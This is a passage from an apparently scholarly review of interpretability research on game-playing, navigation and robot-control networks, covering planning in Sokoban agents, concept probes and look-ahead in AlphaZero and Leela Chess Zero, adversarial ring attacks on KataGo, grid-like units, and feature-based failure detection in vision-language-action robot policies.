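There is some evidence of planning in networks other than DRC(3,3). Taufeeque and colleagues found similar plans and pacing in a smaller version with one layer and one tick, though it planned less far ahead. They also report signs of planning in a ResNet, which has no memory. Bush and colleagues report such signs both in a ResNet and in a DRC agent that plays a simplified Pac-Man. All of these networks process a grid with convolutional filters. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* acknowledges that transformers, or networks with a flat memory, might learn a different algorithm.

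The Sokoban network's three layers all seem to extend the same plan, whereas an image classifier's layers progress from simple features to complex ones. Box-movement channels occur in all three layers, and Bush and colleagues' probes worked about equally well in each. Having path channels in several layers also speeds up planning, because a route can grow by a square in each layer.

If much of an agent's planning comes from repeating the same computation, a recurrent agent should need fewer layers than one without memory. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) found this in Sokoban with networks based on DRC. With roughly equal computation, the recurrent agents did best with two to four layers, and the best one, with four, outscored the best non-recurrent agent, which had eight. This result is about performance, so it is consistent with the path-channel account but doesn't confirm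 it.

*Looped Actor* (2026) tests policies that run the same layers repeatedly and can stop when they have computed enough, in six environments including Sokoban. Such an agent could compute for longer without making extra moves. If the explanation of pacing is right, it should walk in fewer loops than DRC and have more complete plans when it makes its first push.

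## Concepts and look-ahead in chess and Go networks

The Sokoban agent does all its planning inside one network, but the best-known chess and Go programs combine a network with a separate search program. The network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and the search program uses these outputs to examine possible continuations. A finding about the network therefore doesn't explain every move the combined program plays.

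### AlphaZero's network and its search

DeepMind's AlphaZero, published in 2018, learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, without any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied how its chess network developed during training. The network takes a position x and computes

(p, v) = f(x)

where p, from the policy head, gives a probability for each move, and v, from the value head, predicts the result of the game. Before the two heads come 20 blocks of convolutional layers with residual connections. Each block outputs 256 channels the size of the board, or 16,384 activations.

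The search program uses Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves the search has already examined. It favours moves that have led to good positions and moves that have a high probability in p but few visits. When it reaches a new position, it runs the network once and includes the resulting v in the average value of each move that led there. In AlphaZero's training games, the search ran 800 simulations per move, and the program tended to play the move it had visited most.

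The network then trains to predict these visit counts and the final result. Suppose it gives an obvious capture a probability of 70 per cent and a sacrifice 10 per cent, but the search finds that the sacrifice wins and spends 600 of its 800 simulations on it. The training target for the sacrifice is then 75 per cent. A network that could work out some consequences in a single pass would fit such targets better, so this training favours look-ahead within the network.

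### Human concepts in the network

McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Some of their concepts came from the evaluation formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and they wrote another 116 themselves. One simple concept equals 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. A more complicated one, mobility, compares how freely the two sides' pieces can move.

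For each concept, they trained a linear probe on every block of networks saved at different points in training. The positions came from human games. A penalty on the size of the probe's weights kept most of them at zero, so that each probe used only a few of the 16,384 activations. For concepts with a range of values, the score was

r² = 1 − Σ (c − ĉ)² / Σ (c − c̄)²

where c is the true value, ĉ the prediction and c̄ the average. If the true values are 0, 2 and 4 and the predictions are 0.5, 2 and 3.5, the score is 0.94. Always guessing the average scores 0.

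| Concept | What happened to the probe's score |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score for the position | Low until about 16,000 training steps, then above 0.75 after ten blocks from 64,000 steps on |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Rose throughout the network |
| Stockfish's score for threats | Peaked in an early block, then fell sharply |
| Stockfish's score for material (the pieces each side has) | Fell in later blocks after 100,000 steps |
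| Number of pawns on squares of the bishop's colour | Low even at its best |

Many concepts first became easier to decode at around 32,000 steps, about 3 per cent of the way through training. The 2022 journal version adds that scores typically rose with depth and levelled off after about block 10, so the later blocks may choose moves or compute things that were not on the list of concepts. It also compares the probes with baselines that use the raw input, an untrained network or random labels. Random labels scored zero everywhere, and the other two baselines scored low for many concepts, so training made those concepts easier to decode.

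The falling scores may mean that the network computes threats early, uses them in later calculations and then discards them, or that it keeps them in a form that a linear probe can't read. In either case, a researcher who examined only the last layer, as Zahavy and colleagues did with their Atari maps, could miss the threats.

### What the probes leave open

All of this shows that information can be decoded. McGrath and colleagues then related the concepts to the network's output by predicting v from a handful of them. When the only inputs were differences in piece counts, the weights settled near the values beginners learn for each piece. In a second model, material began to matter at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. But this is still a correlation, because a concept can predict v even if no part of the network computes that concept.

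The order of learning has independent support from play. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, looked at 100 games from each of three matches between successive versions of AlphaZero, before he had seen the other results:

| Versions compared, by training steps | Main improvement, in Kramnik's view |
|---|---|
| 16,000 and 32,000 | Judging the value of pieces |
| 32,000 and 64,000 | Judging king safety in unbalanced positions |
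| 64,000 and 128,000 | Judging which attacks will succeed |

Networks with similar concepts can still prefer different moves. A second training run produced much the same pattern of probe scores. Yet when McGrath and colleagues compared four runs on the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening, two networks gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two gave a different reply over 85 per cent. Chess theorists consider both replies sound.

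A probe may also detect something slightly different from its label. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe overestimated White's score, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a pending capture because Stockfish's search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture.

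A causal test would be harder in chess than in CoinRun, where the researchers could remove a buzzsaw detector and count deaths by buzzsaw. For example, if a queen can be captured and can't move away without exposing its own king to check, any change to the position that makes the queen safe also changes at least one other concept. McGrath and colleagues did not edit the network's activations instead, and they describe their results as correlations.

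### Moves that take several layers to compute

McGrath and colleagues also used non-negative matrix factorisation, the method OpenAI used on its CoinRun agent, to condense each block's activations into 36 patterns. One pattern marks the squares a player's pieces can reach diagonally. In the first block it covers moves of up to three squares. Longer moves appear in later blocks, because a network with 3 by 3 filters needs several layers to compute a bishop's move across the board. Another pattern, in the third block, roughly counts the opponent's pieces that can move to each square.

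This progression from simple to complex differs from an image classifier's progression from edges to textures to objects. The input already encodes where every piece is, so the early layers compute what the pieces can do instead of detecting objects.

Not every unit follows the progression. McGrath and colleagues measured which pieces on which squares tended to accompany a high activation. One channel at e4 responded to opposing pawns in the centre in all 20 blocks, a consistency that residual connections make easy. Another channel at e4 responded at first to an enemy bishop on that square and, by the last block, to a knight attacking it. Most of the patterns in later blocks remain unexplained.

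### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero might have and people lack, which probes for human concepts would miss. According to the 2025 journal version, they began with the search. They took the line of play it preferred and a line it had rejected, and ran the positions from both through the network. They then looked for a direction v in activation space (not the value estimate) such that

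v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ

at each step t, where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations for the preferred and rejected lines. Of the directions that fit, they wanted the one that used the fewest activations. If the preferred line avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

A direction found this way might be useless, or might describe something every chess player knows. To test for usefulness, Schut and colleagues trained another network on positions that matched the concept and kept the concept only if the training helped the network with similar positions. To test for novelty, they compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. In two late layers, the activations from AlphaZero's games had a higher rank than those from the grandmasters' games, meaning they contained more independent patterns. The raw positions from AlphaZero's games had a lower rank than the human ones,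 so the difference did not come simply from more varied positions. They then kept concepts that the patterns in human games could not account for well.

They showed matching positions to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. In one example, White has a queen and rooks aimed at a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero moves its queen back to the first row and regroups on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and relieves the pressure on the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

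After studying AlphaZero's choices, all four grandmasters became better at finding its moves in positions of this kind. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and small. Some of the gain might come from getting used to the kind of position AlphaZero favors. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions could have shown whether it did.

The result suggests that the selected positions have something in common that an expert can learn, but it doesn't show that AlphaZero's network uses the direction v when it chooses a move. The concepts also come from comparing lines that the search explored, so they may describe the network and search together better than the network alone.

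### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

McGrath and colleagues' probe for checkmate threats suggests that AlphaZero's network looks at least one move ahead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found stronger evidence in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. They studied the network with search switched off. Without search, a slightly smaller Leela network has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, well above most amateurs but below the best human players.

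This network is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. It has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it keeps a separate list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. A head computes a weight for every pair of squares, 4,096 in all, and each weight determines how much information one square receives from another. The network learned to imitate the search results of an earlier version, whereas AlphaZero's network learned from its own games.

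Jenner and colleagues needed positions that are hard to solve without looking ahead. They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning move, and kept those that the network solved but a much smaller Leela network did not. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious, so that there was one clear line to look for. This left 22,500 puzzles. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and White moves a rook to h4 with checkmate. The checkmate is the third move, counting both players' moves.

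To find where the network stores the information it uses, they used activation patching. They made a small change to each position, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the winning move but hardly affected the small network's output. Then they ran the network on the original position, replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position, and measured the resulting drop in the log odds of the winning move, log(p / (1 − p)). They also cut connections by setting attention weights to zero.

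| Intervention | Drop in log odds of the winning first move |
|---|---|
| Patch the square where the third move lands, layer 10 | 1.88 on average (for example, from 50% to 13%) |
| Patch whichever of 61 other squares matters most, layer 10 | 0.55 on average (from 50% to 37%) |
| Zero one attention weight, linking the third move's square to the first move's | Over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles |
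| Block information leaving the third move's square in heads that match the moving piece | At least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles |

The 61 squares are all those on the board except the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. The altered square mattered most in early layers, the third move's square in middle layers and the first move's square in layers near the end. In the example, information about the rook's checkmate on h4 helps the network choose the knight move to g6.

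The single attention weight in the third row is one of about 1.5 million in the network. It belongs to L12H12, a head in the twelfth layer, and carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the earlier one. Setting it to zero had a much larger effect than setting all of the head's other 4,095 weights to zero.

The last row covers heads whose attention follows the moves of one type of piece. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. The network could still take the move into account, but not what the rook would attack from there. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square instead, had little effect.

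Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square from the activations, given the landing square of the first. The probe was right 92 per cent of the time after layer 12, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained copy of the network. This result is less surprising because they had kept only puzzles that had one clear line and that the network solved. The interventions are more important because they show that the network uses information stored on the square of a future move.

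### How far the look-ahead goes

Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, as a search would. They also have no precise account of the network's algorithm, unlike the researchers who traced the Sokoban network's weights.

The choice of puzzles also limits the conclusion. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83 per cent of them, compared with 47 per cent in the original collection, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally much weaker when the two squares differed. For L12H12 the result was reversed, with the single weight mattering less than the other 4,095 together. The network may have a mechanism suited to sacrifices rather than a general method for looking two moves ahead.

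Later papers study look-ahead in the same network. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) also uses activation patching, on a version that Jenner and colleagues had retrained to take only the current position as input. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats their tests on what it calls forgotten puzzles, in which the winning move keeps some probability but the network doesn't settle on it, to find out whether look-ahead failed in these positions or worked but was overridden. It concludes that preferences learned in training can override look-ahead. If so, finding look-ahead in the activations isn't enough to show that it will decide the move.

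### Ladders in Go

A Go pattern called a ladder is a natural test of look-ahead. Players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, the empty points next to it are its liberties, and a group with no liberties is captured. In a ladder, the attacker leaves a group with one liberty, the defender extends the group to gain another, and the attacker takes that one away too. The chase zigzags across the board. The attacker captures the group if the chase reaches the edge, but a single defending stone in the path can save the group. A player therefore has to follow a long series of forced moves or know to check for a stone on the far side.

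*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* examines how Leela Zero, an open-source Go program first released in 2017 and distinct from Leela Chess Zero, evaluates ladders. A very small set of the network's components was causally responsible for these evaluations. This result goes beyond decoding, but it doesn't establish whether the components follow the ladder move by move or use a shortcut that gives the same answer in ordinary games.

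The same study found channels that keep their meaning through the whole network, much like AlphaZero's detector for central pawns. It also examined the weights of the two heads directly and found that the network stores information about the probability of passing along the top edge of the board, and information about the value of the position in checkerboard patterns. Neither arrangement matches how people think about Go, so a researcher working from a list of human concepts would probably not have looked for them.

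### Rings that defeat superhuman programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by a second program trained to beat it. This adversary gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures the group when KataGo fails to defend it in time. The team's Go expert learned to carry out the attack without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

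The adversary could beat KataGo even when KataGo searched with up to 10 million visits per move, 12,500 times as many simulations as AlphaZero ran per move in its training games. The search relies on the network to suggest moves and evaluate the resulting positions. If the network gives almost no probability to the move that would save the ring and still rates the ring as safe, the search will mostly explore other moves. It can still detect the danger by reaching the capture, but that may be many moves away.

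The failure suggests that the network's rule for judging whether a group is safe matches the real rule only for the kinds of group that are common in its training games. Large rings are rare in ordinary play, so few training games could have corrected the mismatch. The CoinRun agent that ran past a moved coin had a similar problem.

One possible explanation is that the network counts liberties by passing information from stone to stone, with each stone adding the liberties its neighbours report to its own total. If a straight chain has three liberties at one end, the stone at the other end gets the correct total, 3. In a ring, the same three liberties are reported from both directions and counted twice, so the total is 6 and a group in danger looks safe. This is only an illustration, but it fits the view among Go programmers that networks have trouble counting the liberties of large groups.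 It would also explain why a group's shape affects the network's evaluation so much, even though the rules treat all shapes the same.

### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tests how well this worked by training the adversary further against the repaired versions:

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games won by the new adversary |
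|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

Between these two versions, the developer had added positions from the first adversary in the table to the training data. The second adversary got around this with a bigger, oblong ring. It succeeded less often than the original attack did against KataGo without the extra training, and the study suggests that this training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. The attacks also differ in the shapes inside the ring, though these hardly affect correct play and a person can easily deal with all of them.

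The added positions seem to have corrected the network's play only on rings much like those in the new training data. If they had taught it that a ring is captured like any other group, making the ring bigger should not have helped the attacker. Either the network still relies on its old rule and has learned exceptions to it, or its design makes it hard to carry the necessary information all the way round a large ring. More examples might eventually fix the first problem, but the second would probably need a different architecture.

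Researchers could try to distinguish these explanations by comparing the network's activations on rings and ordinary groups, as *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* began to do. If they could find the activations that represent a group's safety, they could copy them from an ordinary group in the same danger into the ring. If the network then defended the ring, that would show that it can respond to danger correctly but fails to detect it in rings.

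## Internal maps and movement codes in navigation and robot policies

Unlike chess and Go networks, which receive the whole board at every move, a robot crossing a building sees only what is in front of its camera. It has to keep track of where it is and what its limbs are doing, so positions, directions and phases of a movement are more natural features to look for in its network than edges and objects.

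### Grid-like units and where they come from

An animal can find its way home in the dark by adding up its own movements, a process called path integration. If it walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north, it can return in a straight line to its starting point 5 metres away. Neuroscientists link path integration to grid cells, which are neurons in the mammalian brain. Each grid cell fires at many places in a room, and these places form a regular hexagonal pattern.

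One theory is that this repeating code lets the brain calculate a direct route to a goal. Suppose one group of cells repeats every 3 metres along a corridor and another every 5 metres. An animal at 7 metres is 1 metre into the first group's cycle and 2 metres into the second's, while a goal at 11 metres is 2 metres into the first and 1 metre into the second. The goal is 1 metre ahead in the first cycle and 4 metres ahead in the second, counting forwards and wrapping around at the end of each cycle. Within 7 metres in either direction, only 4 metres forwards fits both.

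Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, trained a recurrent network to path-integrate, or track its position from its own velocity, in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square. They trained it to output, at each step, the correct activity of artificial "place cells" (each active near one spot) and "head direction cells" (each active for one heading). After 15 seconds of movement, the trained network's position estimate was off by 16 centimetres on average, compared with 91 for an untrained one.

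In the layer just before the output, 129 of the 512 units resembled grid cells. Others responded to walls or to head direction. The proportion of grid-like units was similar across 100 repetitions, but no grid-like units appeared without regularisation such as dropout. In this network, dropout silenced a random half of the layer's units at every step.

The training described so far was supervised. Banino and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a policy network, which took the layer's activations as input and learned to reach a hidden goal. Whenever the agent reached the goal, the policy network also received a "goal code", a stored copy of the activations from that spot.

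The researchers then replaced the goal code with the code for another place. The agent walked straight to that place and circled it, although the goal was not there. This is good causal evidence that the policy uses the code as a destination. The substitute code came from a real location, so its activations stayed within their normal range. The swap changes the whole layer, however, so it can't isolate the effect of the grid-like units. To test those, the researchers silenced the most grid-like units in the goal code and compared the effect with silencing other units. They report that silencing the grid-like units did more harm, as they had predicted.

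Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, challenged the idea that grid cells emerge naturally from such training. They trained path-integrating networks with many settings. Almost all the networks learned the task, but grid-like units almost never appeared unless the designers had chosen and tuned the target outputs to produce them. In a 2023 follow-up, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

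Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, reported grid-like behaviour in networks trained on non-spatial tasks. If so, finding grid-like units in a network is weak evidence that it uses them to navigate.

The disagreement continues. The review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) describes several later recurrent networks that develop grid cells when trained to path-integrate, and argues that path integration aligns the axes of the cells' patterns. But some of these networks were also trained to predict place cells of a particular shape, a design choice of the kind Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. The review adds that no trained model has yet been shown to path-integrate by the mechanism used in hand-built models of grid cells.

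The more important limitation for policy networks is that Banino and colleagues' grid-like units came from training on supervised targets. Their experiments show that a policy can use such a code when given one, but they don't show that reward alone would produce it.

### Maps in the memory of agents that cannot see

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents by reward alone, using a version of PPO. The agents moved through simulated copies of real houses and had to reach a point given by its coordinates relative to the start. They sensed only their own movement, so they could discover a wall only by bumping into it. The network was a general-purpose recurrent network with no built-in map.

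The agents reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of episodes in houses they had never visited. Their path efficiency averaged 62.9 per cent. An agent that walks 10 metres when 8 would have been enough scores 80 per cent, and a failed episode scores 0. A hand-written rule that heads for the goal and follows any wall it meets scored 46 per cent on the same measure, even with a hint at each wall about which way to turn.

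This success depended on memory. The agents almost always failed when their memory was limited to the most recent observation, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel. The agents also learned to detect collisions without a collision sensor. A linear probe on the memory predicted with 98 per cent accuracy whether the last move had hit something, and ten of the 3,072 memory units were enough for 96 per cent.

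Wijmans and colleagues tested whether the memory contained anything like a map by giving one agent's final memory, saved after it had reached its goal, to a second agent starting the same journey. The second agent had been trained separately to use such memories but had never seen this house. It took shortcuts that cut out the first agent's detours, and its path efficiency was 85.0 per cent.

Second agents with the transplanted memory scored about 22 points higher than the first agent, but only about 13 points higher than second agents that started with an empty memory or with memory from an untrained network moved along the same path. The 13-point difference is a better estimate of what the trained memory contributes. The transplant helped just as much on the way back from the goal to the start, which would be hard to explain if the memory held only a list of turns.

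The researchers also trained a separate decoder network to draw a floor plan from the memory. They scored each plan by dividing the area shared by the drawn and real free space by the total area the two cover. The average was 32.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for memories from an untrained network. Some of what the decoder drew came from patterns it had learned from houses. For example, when an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often added a parallel wall to make a corridor.

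The floor plans show that spatial information can be decoded, and the transplants show that another trained agent can use it. Neither experiment shows that the first agent uses a map to choose its next step, and Wijmans and colleagues do not trace how the network builds one. The stored information is also selective. A decoder recovered the agent's past positions less accurately on detours that had led nowhere, perhaps because training favoured remembering only what helped the agent reach its goal.

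Two further results limit how widely the finding applies. Agents trained in one house with fixed coordinates memorised the shortest routes, so they succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one. The researchers also found no conclusive evidence of a decodable map in agents with a depth camera. They suspect that sight allows simpler solutions, so only the blind agents had to build something like a map.

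A later study, *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* (2025), reports two kinds of module in its agents' recurrent units, one for heading directly towards a goal and one for following learned transitions between places. The study tested whether units responded to particular regions and landmarks. Such responses are only correlations, so establishing what each module does would still require an intervention.

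### A virtual rodent with slow and fast layers

Movement differs from navigation because a single decision such as "jump" has to become many small, well-timed forces. In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) built a simulated rat with 38 controllable degrees of freedom, a camera on its head and sensors for its joints and paws. They trained one network by reinforcement learning to jump over gaps, collect orbs in a maze, climb out of a hilly bowl, and tap a ball twice with a forepaw, 800 milliseconds apart. On the bowl task, the network also learned by copying a specialist agent.

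The network has two recurrent parts. The "core" combines visual and bodily input and learns only to predict reward. The "policy" layers use the core's output and direct sensory input to produce movements. Activity in core units typically rose and fell over 1 to 10 seconds, while activity in policy units changed within a fraction of a second.

Merel and colleagues related activity to behaviour by sorting moments of movement into 50 groups and measuring how similar each pair of groups was, first in the body's motion and then in a layer's activations. If trotting resembles galloping but not rearing in both measurements, the layer's activity matches that aspect of the motion. They made separate comparisons for fast movements, such as the swing of a leg, and slower ones, such as a turn.

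| Part of the network | Match with behaviour | Across the four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Moderate, stronger for slow movements | Mostly different activity for each task |
| First of three policy layers | Stronger for slow movements | Partly shared |
| Last of three policy layers | Stronger for fast movements | Partly shared |

The core and policy differ partly by design, because the core learned to predict reward and the policy learned to act. The ordering within the policy layers is more informative. Their features progress from longer behaviours to shorter movements towards the output, whereas an image classifier's features grow more complex. Yet even the last policy layer did not strongly represent individual forces or joint movements. Its activity was more like a code for behaviours, which the final step converted into forces.

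During the double tap, units in each layer peaked one after another, and their peaks spanned the whole interval between the taps. The agent could use this sequence to time the second tap, since each unit marks a different moment, but observing the sequence doesn't establish that it does.

Merel and colleagues also held chosen units at their average activation during the double-tap task. Fixing 64 units in the last policy layer disrupted a spinning jump that the agent used to reach the ball. Fixing core units left the jump intact but sometimes made the agent miss the target. Replaying the activity recorded during a spin sometimes made the agent spin, but only from suitable postures, and more reliably in layers near the output. These results support separate roles for the core and the policy layers, though the tests that fixed units covered only one task and two trained networks.

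Later analyses of simpler simulated bodies have not tested this account. Cohan and colleagues, for example, counted linear regions in 2022 but did not look for behaviours or timescales. A linear policy can make HalfCheetah run, so running alone doesn't require separate slow and fast layers. Such layers may be useful to the rodent because it had to choose among several behaviours using its camera.

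### Robot policies that learn from demonstrations

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action policy, or VLA. Engineers start with a vision-language model trained on large collections of images and text from the web, then train it on recorded demonstrations of robots performing tasks. It learns to map a camera image and a written instruction to the demonstrated action. This is imitation learning, which uses no reward. OpenVLA and π0, two widely studied VLAs, learned this way. Their features may come from the web data or the demonstrations, so they aren't evidence of what reinforcement learning produces.

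Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for word-like concepts in these policies. Part of each layer computes a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

output = Σ fᵢ(x) · wᵢ

where fᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i and wᵢ is that unit's fixed vector. Each vector makes certain words or action codes more likely as the network's output, which gives a rough label for the unit. A unit that favours "slow", "slowly" and "gradual" would get the label "slow".

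Units with recognisable patterns were about as common after robot training as before it, although the trained policy outputs only actions. Action codes appeared in every layer but were most common in the last. Further training for a particular robot mainly changed which action codes the units favoured and had little effect on which words they favoured.

To test whether the units affected movement as their labels suggested, Häon and colleagues set groups of 10 or 20 units to a fixed value while OpenVLA controlled a simulated arm. Fixing groups labelled "fast" moved the arm 28 per cent further on average than fixing groups labelled "slow". Fixing groups labelled "up" had almost no effect in early layers but a clear effect in late layers.

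They also trained a version of π0 on 75 recordings of one task and 120 of another, then tested it on a real arm. The "low" group produced the lowest paths when the robot carried a toy penguin to a basket. The "slow" group produced the smallest predicted movements in the other task, but the robot did not perform them because it carried out only the unmodified policy's actions. The "high" and "fast" groups made little difference in either task. Randomly chosen units also had little effect, which suggests that the successful labels were meaningful.

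### Using features to detect and explain failures

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on three vision-language-action (VLA) models: OpenVLA, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA. An earlier study, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, had classed at most one feature in ten as general and the rest as memorised. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the earlier study found so few general features partly because it averaged activations over each whole frame. They instead analyse every image patch, word and action position separately.

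They also named features by a fixed rule instead of by eye. A feature gets a name from a prepared list, such as "gripper closing next", only if the name is true at least 90 per cent of the times the feature is active, and it keeps the name only if this holds in new episodes. On OpenVLA, no individual neurons, random directions or features from an untrained copy of the network got a name. The rule limits false alarms but allows many omissions, because a feature can pass while it is active in only 5 per cent of the cases its name covers. At most 59 of the 16,384 features in any one OpenVLA autoencoder kept a name in new starting positions.

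The researchers then held single features at 1.5 times their highest recorded activation while the policy controlled a simulated arm. On OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 movements. The share of steps in the named direction rose from 0–25 per cent to 92–100 per cent, while other features and random directions raised it by at most 8 percentage points.

On π0.5, the features had the opposite effect. Strengthening the feature named for movement along +x reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36 to 6 per cent. Probes trained with labels gave the same reversed result, so the autoencoder was not the cause. A feature can thus predict an action almost perfectly and still push the policy away from it, which decoding alone would not have revealed.

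To detect failures, Ahmed and colleagues recorded whether each named feature was active, how often it had been active recently and how often it had switched on or off. A linear formula turns these numbers into a failure score s:

s − s̄ = Σ wⱼ · (zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

where zⱼ is one of the numbers, z̄ⱼ is its average in successful attempts, wⱼ is its weight and s̄ is the average score in successful attempts. If "gripper closing next" is normally active in 10 per cent of recent frames but is now active in 60 per cent, and its weight is 4, it adds 2 to the score. The largest contributions provide the explanation. For example, the policy may have decided to close the gripper before any feature registered that the gripper was near the bowl.

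The table compares this monitor with one that uses all the layer's activations. Each figure is the chance that a failed attempt gets a higher score than a successful one, so guessing would give 0.5:

| Policy and task | All activations | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated, Spatial tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA, simulated, Object tasks | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| OpenVLA, simulated, Goal tasks | 0.92 | 0.92 |
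| LingBot-VLA, simulated, lifting a pot | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| LingBot-VLA, simulated, pressing a bell | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| π0.5, simulated, four tasks | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid on a stove | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| π0.5, real robot, stacking cups | 0.61 | 0.60 |

In simulation, the named features lose little of the information about failure. The real-robot results come from only 19 attempts at the stove task and 22 with the cups, and their margins of error include chance-level performance. The operator also stopped failing attempts about two seconds after they went wrong, which left little failing behavior to detect. The best of several alternative monitors scored 0.84 on the stove task and caught 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm, but these results probably overstate its accuracy because it was selected using so few attempts.

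The explanations were less successful than the alarms. A language model turned each record of active features into a short note, and on OpenVLA 85 to 89 per cent of the notes' statements matched the record. But the notes were right about the type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, and on the real robot in 3 of the 8 stove failures that could be checked. A note could describe the named features accurately and still miss the cause because the list of feature names didn't include the stages that distinguish one kind of failure from another. Ahmed and colleagues have not yet tested on a real robot whether changing a feature changes the movement.

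Häon and colleagues compare policies before and after imitation, and Ahmed and colleagues compare trained networks with untrained ones. Neither VLA study compares the features of one robot policy before and after reinforcement learning. A direct test could start with a VLA trained by imitation, train one copy further by reward and another by the same amount of imitation, and run the original and both copies on the same recorded frames. Features that changed only in the copy trained by reward would be candidates for what reinforcement learning had added. Holding those features fixed during new attempts would show whether the robot had come to depend on them.
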